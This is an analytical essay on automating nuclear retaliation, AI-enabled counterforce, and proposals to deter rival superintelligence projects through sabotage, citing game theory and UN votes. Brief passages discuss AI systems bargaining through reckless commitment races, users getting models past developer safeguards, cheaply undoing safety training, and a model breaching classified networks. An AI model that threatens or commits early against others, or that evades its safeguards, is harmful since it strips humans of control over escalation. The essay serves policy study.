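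A rival may be more tempted to look for ways to blind or disable the machine than to do either of these, because that could be cheaper and easier to hide. It makes sense only if the rival thinks it can interfere without setting the machine off, so the rival has more reason to try if the machine ignores lost data than if it treats lost data as a sign of attack. Either way, the owner can't be sure that nobody has already tampered with the machine, and may add backup sensors or make it more sensitive.

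A rival would strike earlier in a crisis if it thought war was likely and could gain by moving first. A working dead hand reduces that gain, since killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation. The dangerous period is just before the owner switches the machine on, and announcing the time in advance invites an attack before then. In the earlier example, the attacker expects to lose 500 on average by waiting, and is deterred only if the chance of a reply is above 51%. If that chance is 40% now and will be 95% once the machine is on, the rival does better by attacking now than by waiting until the machine is on, when it will be deterred.

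Finally, the rival might use a machine of its own to react faster. This makes sense only for a state that could, within minutes, lose its weapons or its ability to give orders. A state gains nothing from speed if its submarines are safely at sea, or if its machine retaliates only after it detects explosions.

Reacting faster leaves less time to catch mistakes. Suppose operators or software can clear up half of the remaining false alarms every two minutes. About 3% would still be unresolved after ten minutes, compared with 25% after four. A state that cut its machine's waiting time from ten minutes to four would launch by mistake eight times as often. If its rival did the same, both would be in more danger, even if neither had bought new weapons.

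### Three versions of the choice

A simple game shows when two states would both automate retaliation. Each state chooses whether to automate or keep human control, and receives a payoff, with higher numbers being better. If both keep human control, each gets 3. If only one automates, it gets 4, perhaps because its rival gives way more often in disputes, and the rival gets 1. If both automate, the advantages cancel out but the accident risk remains, so each gets 2.

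Each state in this game does better by automating, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps human control, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival automates. Both states therefore automate and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept human control, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Jervis notes that cooperation becomes possible if the players expect to meet repeatedly. Suppose a state that automates gains one point a year until its rival notices and does the same, after which it loses one point a year. The threat of being copied can deter both states from automating, but only if each would quickly discover that the other had done so, and software is easy to hide. If the rival takes ten years to discover the system, the state that automated first gains ten points before it starts to lose any.

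Now suppose that automating alone yields 2 instead of 4, because it adds little deterrence and brings a risk of accidents. Each state then does better by matching its rival. Keeping human control yields 3 rather than 2 if the rival also keeps it, and automating yields 2 rather than 1 if the rival automates. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual automation, and each state has to guess what the other will do. If a state thinks its rival will keep human control with probability q, keeping human control yields 3q + (1 − q) on average and automating yields 2, so restraint is better whenever q is above one half.

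This is the stag hunt, which Jervis takes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag and eat well, but each may chase a rabbit if he fears the others will leave. In this game, a false rumour that a rival had automated retaliation could start a race that neither state wanted.

In the third version, a state that automates alone again gets 4, but both get 0 if both automate, because two machines facing each other are very likely to cause a war. Each state now wants to automate if its rival won't and to hold back if its rival will. This is the game of chicken, and whoever commits first gets the 4. If neither knows what the other is doing, the game's equilibrium is for each to automate half the time, so both will automate in a quarter of cases.

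| Version | Both keep human control | Automating alone | Rival automates alone | Both automate | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both automate |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Depends on trust |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Whoever commits first wins |

Which game the states are in depends on two things. The first is whether a state whose rival has no machine is better off automating than keeping human control, after allowing for accidents. A state with secure submarines probably isn't, which makes the stag hunt the best description, but a state with a few exposed missiles and one command bunker might be. The second is how dangerous it is for both states to have machines, compared with being the only state without one. Automating in reply may be tolerable if the machines are slow and wait for explosions, but it may be the worst outcome if they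 are fast and react to each other's alerts.

Governments may also overlook the best option. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway towards a region near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and recommended that Britain build. It left out the possibility that neither would. A defence ministry that similarly ignored the possibility of neither state automating would automate in all three versions of the game above, because the best remaining payoff always goes to a state that has automated.

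### The race to commit first

Players in the game of chicken gain by committing early, and Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this could be disastrous for advanced AI systems that bargain with each other. The argument applies to agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to threats it believes. It therefore wants to commit first, so that the others have to adapt to it.

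Each agent gains by committing sooner, though all would be better off if they thought for longer first. An agent that commits early does so before learning much about the other side. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they differ slightly on what counts as a fair demand. When they meet, each sees the other as a bully, and they end up at war. A commitment gives an agent an advantage only if the other side learns of it before making its own. A state that builds a dead hand in secret, as the Soviet Union did, binds itself without gaining that advantage.

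A government might program its retaliatory software to treat the jamming of its warning satellites as the start of a nuclear attack. A rival that doesn't know this might plan to jam those satellites as a routine step in a conventional war. The jamming could then trigger nuclear retaliation, even if each plan looked reasonable to the people who wrote it.

A reader of Kokotajlo's post proposed giving in to unfair demands only some of the time, so that making one gains nothing on average. In the chicken game above, a state that automates gets 4 if its rival holds back and 0 if the rival automates too. If the rival has promised to automate in reply 30% of the time, the state that automates gets 2.8 on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But this works only if others believe the promise, and the rival may have to carry it out. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical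 problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed a solution for superintelligent AI, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw.

Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and they may be weaker between states. Governments care about their reputations and about who started a quarrel, and they can't easily prove that they have given up control. A government that can't convince its rival gains nothing by committing first. Commitment races become more worrying if states find a way to make automated threats believable, because each would then have a reason to commit before its rivals.

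### Finding the weapons that are supposed to survive

Counterforce AI would worsen the answers to both of Jervis's questions. It would give attackers more of an advantage by exposing the weapons a state relies on for retaliation, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary intelligence work.

The idea is older than modern AI. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes an American research project of the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment. It would have used the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for crewed B-2 bombers to strike Soviet mobile launchers with nuclear weapons.

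Finding a launcher is only part of the problem, because it can drive away while the weapon is in the air. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the area is nine times as large. (A launcher that has to stay on roads has fewer places to go.)

The RAND Corporation, where Geist and Lohn worked, has modelled how many warheads it would take to destroy one launcher. With a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three of the larger American submarine warheads, at 475 kilotons each, or five of the smaller 100-kiloton ones to be confident of success. With nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby, it would need only one or two warheads, and from close enough even conventional weapons might work. Better image analysis can't shorten the flight time,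 so an attacker would have to station weapons near the launchers. The other side would probably notice, which would give it some warning but also a reason to panic.

AI might matter least in a surprise attack, the case that people fear most. According to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a detailed analysis by pimpale on a personal blog, Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in known garrisons in peacetime. An attacker that struck without warning could hit the garrisons without tracking any launchers. Tracking becomes important once the other side is on alert and has dispersed its launchers.

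That leaves the submarines at sea, which have not always stayed hidden. Pimpale notes that the United States tracked almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. The blog post argues that AI could speed up military research so much that either the United States or China could carry out a disarming strike by the mid-2030s, two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI.

An attacker needs to find every submarine, or nearly every one. Suppose five are at sea and the search finds each one 90% of the time. The chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An attacker with 10 to gain from success and 990 to lose from failure would need to be about 99% sure of finding them all, which means finding each one 99.8% of the time. These figures assume that the searches are independent, which may not be true, because a single breakthrough in sensors could expose all five submarines and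 a single successful trick could hide them all.

Missile defence could make up for some of the failures, and pimpale considers it essential to the whole plan. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and pimpale puts the chance that each hits its target at 55%. Firing four at every incoming missile would raise the chance of a hit to about 96% if their failures were independent, but 11 missiles would then use up all 44 interceptors. A modern Russian missile submarine carries 16 missiles, each with several warheads. Pimpale proposes about 100,000 interceptors in space and expects AI to make them affordable. No country has shown that AI can lower costs that far, and pimpale accepts that the need for physical experiments would limit how much AI could speed up the work.

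Defenders can also adapt by keeping more submarines at sea, dispersing launchers, digging tunnels, building decoys and trying to deceive the attacker's software. When Geist and Lohn brought AI and nuclear specialists together in 2017, one group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on how AI can generate convincing fakes, disagreed because most machine learning could be fooled. AI has improved enormously since then, so the participants' doubts about what it could recognise are much less convincing now, though the limits set by flight time have not changed.

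Pimpale thinks an attacker with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next one, but concedes that the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier to maintain than the ability to stop retaliation. For now the evidence favours the defender at sea but is less clear on land, especially for a country with few launchers and little room to hide them.

### A capability that rivals only believe in

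A state may react to a rival's counterforce AI long before the technology works. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising if a rival merely believes it is effective, and that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that fully works. The owner may be tempted to use it, while the target may think it still has time to save its forces by launching them or building more.

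Russia's behaviour gives this some support. Geist and Lohn write that Moscow once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It seems to have changed its plans because it feared the United States could find the mobile missiles, and it began to develop the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile with several warheads. A Sarmat would probably not survive an attack on its silo without special defences, so Russian leaders would be under pressure to launch it before American missiles arrived. If this reading is right, the United States became less safe because of a capability it may not have had. However, the evidence comes largely from debates in the Russian military press, and Russia also had American missile defences in mind.

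A state can also alarm countries it wasn't thinking about. For example, the United States wants to be able to track the mobile missiles of a small nuclear power such as North Korea, but Russia and China fear that the same technology could eventually threaten them.

Leaders can also overestimate how safe their forces are. Jervis remarks that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. An AI that accurately showed a government how vulnerable its forces were could create the same pressure.

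### When two machines react to each other

Two machines that are built to fire only after nuclear explosions on home territory would not set each other off in a crisis before a bomb exploded. But if one fired by mistake, the other would certainly retaliate, and nobody could stop either of them. Human leaders might instead accept an explanation for a single missile, as a Soviet official suggested to Podvig.

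Machines that react to warning signs can trigger each other to launch even if nothing has exploded. Suppose each machine rates its readiness from 0 to 100 and launches at 100. A sensor fault raises the first machine's readiness by 5 points, so it moves missiles out of their shelters. The second machine detects this and raises its own readiness, which the first machine treats as confirmation of a threat.

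If each machine responds to a rise on the other side with one 80% as large, the steps get smaller and the first machine settles at about 14. If each responds with 120%, the steps grow, and the first machine passes 100 on the sixth exchange. The alarm levels off if the two response rates multiplied together come to less than 1. One cautious machine can therefore be enough to stop the escalation, since 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson built a similar model of arms races, and Jervis thought it fitted Europe before 1914 well. Governments then took months to react to each other, and someone could object at every step, whereas software could go through six exchanges in seconds.

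Something like this has already happened in financial markets. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and recovered much of the loss almost as quickly. US regulators reported that a large investor had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices, at a pace set by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Experts have disagreed about how much that program was to blame, but few dispute that automated trading made the fall faster.

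The selling stopped accelerating when the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back and prices recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled some of the most absurd trades. Two nuclear rivals have no equivalent of an exchange that could pause both their machines, and nobody can cancel a launch. In other ways the parallel overstates the danger. Trading programs constantly interact with thousands of others, while a retaliatory machine could be designed to respond only to explosions. The comparison applies mainly to fast machines that watch each other, which governments could choose not to build.

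### Why there might be no race

Jervis also gives the best reason to think that rivals need not respond at all. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither has to match the other's spending. He estimated that in the 1970s the United States spent less than 1% of its national income on deterring a direct attack, and that most of this was insurance against unlikely disasters. A state that can survive a surprise attack can also wait to see what its rival does before responding, rather than act on what it fears the rival might do.

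He thought missile submarines were particularly good for this. Missiles on submarines can't easily destroy the other side's submarines, so each side can decide how many it needs without counting the other's. Silo-based missiles do threaten each other, so every new one on one side gives the other a reason to add more. By this argument, a state with safe submarines could choose not to respond to a rival's dead hand, though it would still worry about accidents.

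The Cold War does not fit this view well, because the superpowers had missile submarines from the 1960s and still went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. American supporters of a build-up argued, among other things, that other countries would take a smaller arsenal as a sign of weakness, and that an enemy with more weapons could fight and win a limited nuclear war. Jervis answered that both dangers depended largely on what people believed, and that the United States could reduce them by consistently saying that extra weapons were useless and that no nuclear war would stay limited.

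The United States also built much of its arsenal to reassure its allies, and the arsenal's size alarmed Soviet leaders. Geist and Lohn quote Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, who thought a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, but that it took 95% to reassure the Europeans. Automated retaliation could likewise appeal to a government that wants to reassure its allies, even if its own territory is already safe.

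Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike remove the strongest military reason to race, but states may still race because of prestige, allies or bad forecasts. North Korea and Pakistan are also much less able than the United States to put their missiles out of reach at sea, so they have more reason to copy a rival's automated retaliation system or to build one first.

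## Could the same kind of threat stop a rival from building superintelligence?

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to, and some strategists expect governments to threaten each other's projects much as they threaten each other with nuclear retaliation. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025). Hendrycks directs the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the company Scale AI at the time. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone.

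### What a rival would fear

The only state with superintelligence could put vast numbers of AI scientists and engineers to work on weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but worry more that such a state could keep making breakthroughs faster than anyone could copy them. If it learned to find every submarine or intercept every warhead, nuclear retaliation would no longer deter it. They think an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example.

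A small lead could also grow suddenly. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. Suppose two countries are six months apart when the leader's research becomes 12 times faster. By the time the other country reaches the point where the leader sped up, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in six years at its old speed.

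Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that such a gap will open, because progress may stay steady and a country that falls behind may be able to steal the leader's model, which is stored as a file. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and that if it missed a few dozen warheads, an attack could still bring terrible retaliation.

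These doubts may not reassure a government that has to plan for the worst. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. They reply, much as Geist and Lohn did about tracking systems, that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. They also expect an AI race to encourage states to automate nuclear decisions.

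### From spying to missile strikes

Under MAIM, a state would act against a bid for dominance, and the main example is an attempt at intelligence recursion. The state would not attack a data centre just for running a chatbot.

States would begin by spying on each other's projects. If a state saw something alarming, it could covertly sabotage the project, launch a cyberattack on it or disrupt the supply of chips. If these steps failed, it could fire conventional missiles at data centres and the power stations that supply them, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Delaney's list of possible steps, based partly on the original paper, also includes hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating researchers and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics.

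Hendrycks and colleagues think some form of this threat will emerge even if nobody plans it, because states can already spy on and damage each other's projects. They want governments to make the threat more stable by explaining in advance which actions they would respond to and how. They also propose that states build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals check what their computers are doing, perhaps with AI-assisted inspections. States might also share control of off switches.

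States would also have to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable. If one country moved its data centres deep underground, its rivals might conclude that it was preparing to race, and they might attack before the work was finished. Jervis classed defences for cities as offensive weapons for a similar reason. But security weak enough to let a rival government in may also let in criminals and terrorists who want to steal the model.

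### Prevention is not retaliation

A dead hand and MAIM are both meant to deter, but a dead hand retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it can do harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Unlike a dead hand, which waits for nuclear explosions, a saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds, because a state with superintelligence might be able to block any later attack. Nobody knows exactly when the project will succeed, so a government that waits for better evidence may act too late.

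The evidence is also weaker, because a saboteur has to predict what an unfinished AI will be able to do and how its owner will use it. Suppose a state thinks being dominated would be ten times as bad as sabotaging a harmless project, and that sabotage would certainly work. On average, it does better to attack once it thinks there is more than a one in 11 chance, or about 9%, that the project is a real attempt at dominance. If it always attacked at that threshold and its estimates were accurate, about ten of every 11 attacks would hit a harmless project.

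Sabotage also has to be much more reliable than retaliation to deter anyone. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of retaliation deterred an attacker that stood to gain 10 or lose 990. A state racing towards superintelligence might instead stand to gain 990 if it succeeds and lose only the 10 it has spent on the project if it is sabotaged. It would then be deterred only if sabotage were at least 99% likely to succeed. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, similarly object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

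Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful against a state determined to race, because it would push that state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. A state that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. They do not believe a state expecting such a strong response would race whatever the consequences. Their view is more plausible if sabotage could lead to a wider conflict. If the racing state would lose another 490 in that conflict, sabotage would need only a 66% chance of success to deter it. But the saboteur would suffer too, so it has a reason not to start the conflict.

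### The temptation to automate sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would leave the decision to order sabotage to governments rather than a machine. The governments would choose each step and talk to each other between steps, which takes time.

Experts disagree about how much time there would be to act. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years, according to most projections. If they are right, ministers could debate for several weeks and still act, so there would be little reason to automate the decision.

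If Abecassis is right, a government might want software that attacked as soon as it detected a recursion. The software would need a sign that a recursion had begun, but Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that a state could define reliable indicators that a rival was approaching such a tipping point. Software that watched chip purchases and electricity use would be more like the KGB's list of warning signs than a sensor that detects nuclear explosions. Automation would help only if the recursion were too fast for ministers to respond to but software could still detect it, and there may be few such cases.

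Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how a mistake could happen. In his scenario, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence. They activate their sabotage plans, though Arnold mentions in passing that the plans might already have been activated automatically. An official deciding whether to activate them might at least consider other uses for the chips.

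As with retaliation, governments may be more willing to automate cyberattacks than missile launches. Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks autonomy and speed could make a threat more credible but weaken the target's belief that complying will keep it safe. If an AI agent is already inside the target's network and its owner can't reliably call it off, the target has less reason to comply.

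### What the critics say, and the replies

A nuclear attack is easy to recognize, but Wildeford and Delaney see no equally clear line in AI. The United States could add computing power and automate its research a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth starting a war over.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help is a clear enough line. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The limit is unclear, and nobody has tested it by taking down the US power grid, though rivals may have had other reasons not to. Delaney's example is that Russia probably flies its aircraft more cautiously near NATO countries because it doesn't know exactly what would get them shot down.

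This works as long as both sides draw the line in roughly the same place. Full automation is easy to define, but a country might be well ahead while it still employed some human researchers. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. A rival that waited for full automation before attacking might act too late, while one that attacked earlier would be responding to something close to ordinary practice.

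Another objection is that a rival might not see the project. Wildeford and Delaney think a state could hide a data centre underground or spread the work across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI currently needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. But Arnold points out that a state learns little about improvements in a rival's algorithms by counting its chips and buildings. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had developed for much less than American companies were spending.

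Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute this to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They have a point, but their claim that MAIM would make the race more stable still depends on states improving visibility, and a state that thinks it is about to win has good reason to hide its work.

Even successful sabotage might not delay a project for long, because a country can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney suggests that China could act more subtly by planting malicious code in an American model, or just claiming to have done so, so that the United States could no longer trust the model with military work. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the original paper argues that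 stealing a model also counts as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. However, theft leaves two states with a dangerous model instead of one.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same US policy as evidence that vague threats deter, but if it deters China from attacking the American power grid, it may also deter China from sabotaging American data centres.

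Their answer is to escalate gradually, starting with small acts of sabotage that would warn a rival it had crossed a line long before anyone fired a missile. They also say MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who was responsible, since the risk of losing the project deters either way. These two arguments are hard to reconcile. Anonymous sabotage may set a project back, but the victim won't know whose line it has crossed and may blame the wrong country or a faulty cooling system.

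The comparison with Iran, which Hendrycks and Khoja made in September 2025, is not encouraging either. Five months later, an attack killed Iran's supreme leader. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States protects its data centres and commits to massive retaliation if anyone attacks them. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear limits. If China had meanwhile committed to sabotage, the two threats would be incompatible, as in Schelling's example of letters that cross in the post. Automating the American retaliation would add the risk, as with MonsterMind, of hitting the wrong country.

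Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is to slow American AI by at least six months. He puts the chance that China expects superintelligence to disempower it at about 70%. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China carries out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Raising each guess by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

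### An off switch for several countries

Rivals would have less need for sabotage if they could switch off each other's most dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest joint off switches. A group of states could go further and build advanced AI together in shared data centres that several members could shut down.

The members would have to decide how many of them must agree to stop a project. Suppose there are five, each with a 70% chance of noticing a real bid for control and a 5% chance each year of raising a false alarm, and that they judge independently. If any one member can stop the project, they would stop a real bid 99.8% of the time, but would have a 23% chance each year of shutting the project down by mistake. If three members have to agree, they would stop a real bid 84% of the time, and the yearly chance of a mistaken shutdown would fall to about 0.1%.

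Letting one member shut down the computers alone may be the better rule here, though it would be disastrous for nuclear retaliation. A mistaken shutdown wastes time and money but kills nobody, and the members can switch the computers back on. For the same reason, automating an off switch is much easier to justify than automating a missile launch. The main drawback is that any member could threaten a shutdown to get its way on something else. The switch also wouldn't affect a secret project elsewhere or a copy of the model that someone had already taken.

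### Promising not to use the advantage

The leading country could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use superintelligence to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explore how the United States might do this. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether the rival could earn that trust.

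Trust would be hard to earn. If the United States gained overwhelming power, it might no longer care about penalties that restrain it now, such as a damaged reputation. A new president might also have different aims, or the same officials might become more aggressive once domination was within reach.

Spending money to show good intentions would not help much. A costly military exercise can show that a state is willing to fight, but spending can't show that it is peaceful, because an aggressive state would spend as much and break its promise afterwards. The aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive attack, since it hopes to dominate everyone later.

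Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that depend on what the United States does. For example, it could place valuable assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its word. It would have to value those assets more than the prospect of world domination, which is a demanding condition.

The United States could also try to make aggression impossible by training its AI to refuse to help. Companies already publish model specifications, documents that describe how they want their AI to behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. This would be a useful signal but not a guarantee. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with the model's files can undo some kinds of training for little money. A rival would also need to know that no secret model existed, and that the AI would not help build a successor without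 the same limits.

Restraint may still work even if it isn't completely convincing. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that decisive superiority is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy China's government. The combined risk is 12.5%. If American promises reduced only the last probability, to 20%, the combined risk would fall to 5%. If China would go to war only over a risk of at least 10%, it would then stay at peace.

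### The debate since summer 2026

Early critics of MAIM doubted that governments would take superintelligence seriously enough to act, but that objection is now weaker. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026) quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, though this is still well short of a threat to sabotage American data centres.

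Such hacking ability would also change the balance that MAIM relies on. If the country with the best AI is also the best at breaking into other countries' networks and protecting its own, a country that is behind may be the least able to sabotage its rival, even though it has the most need to.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down, and President Trump responded that "Whoever wins AI wins". Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* counters Trump with an argument from Hendrycks and colleagues that an open attempt to monopolise superintelligence would provoke attacks. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to a game of chicken in which a crash could mean extinction. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence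 and want the United States to avoid provoking it into trying.

Others want an agreement instead of threats. Persuasion's article calls for an international ban on superintelligence. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, urged Trump and President Xi Jinping before they met in Washington to strictly contain AI models that improve themselves. That limit is close to the one MAIM would enforce by sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to push governments into developing that capability.

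## What limits have governments accepted, and can they be verified?

The United States, Britain, France and China have promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and India endorsed the principle in October 2026. These are political promises. No treaty bans automated retaliation, and no nuclear-armed state lets foreign inspectors look for it.

### Promises of human control

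In 2021 a US national commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, recommended restrictions on using AI to decide on nuclear strikes. Chris McGuire, then working at the White House, suggested a public commitment. He told ChinaTalk that Defense Department officials found the idea odd. By his account, it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because the officials had bigger problems.

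The review promises "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This covers more than the decision itself, because "informing" includes the warning data that reaches the president and "executing" includes what happens after the order. Britain and France adopted their own versions later that year. Congress added a statement of policy to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, but set no penalty for ignoring it. Under that policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision.

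In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome the same promise from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China made a shorter one that November, when President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not mention warning data or the execution of an order. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, because the two governments had only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. He still considered it a success by the standards of US–China arms control.

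The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026 and planned another exchange by November. Even defining their terms would be useful. SIPRI (2026) compared where China, India and the United States might apply human control, but had to rely heavily on technical journals, news stories and industry reports because official positions were unclear.

India's position became a little clearer in October. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) quotes Manish Tewari, a member of parliament who spoke for India at the United Nations, as saying that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". North Korea's 2022 law, by contrast, calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. When the UN General Assembly listed declarations of human control in December 2025, it included those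 of the United States, China, Britain and France, but none from Russia, which still has Perimeter, or from Pakistan.

### The United Nations vote

That list appears in the preamble to the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. Mexico began consultations on the text in July 2025. It told other delegations in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that the draft would cost nothing and create no new process.

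The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and invites them to explain, as far as national security allows, how they put those policies into practice. The resolution uses the word "demands", but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

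Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed it (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) and the other three (China, India and Pakistan) abstained.

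Britain, France and the United States gave their reason in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They objected that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and in the next sentence they repeated their own promise of human control. They had therefore voted against a demand that they claimed to be meeting already. (The statement also shows that the American promise had survived the change from Biden to Trump.)

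The objection has some substance, because the resolution mentions that AI might help to verify disarmament but not that it might catch a false alarm. Switzerland made a similar criticism but voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, which shows that a government with this concern didn't have to vote no.

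A wider American dislike of international rules on AI may have played a part. The same committee approved a broader resolution on military AI, which the United States opposed after supporting a similar one in 2024. Klare quotes the American delegation warning that the broader text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology.

Egypt, which supported the nuclear resolution, complained that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition in order to win the nuclear states' support, and that those states had still "elected to turn their back". The votes are a poor guide to each government's intentions. Britain voted the same way as North Korea, despite having promised human control three years earlier.

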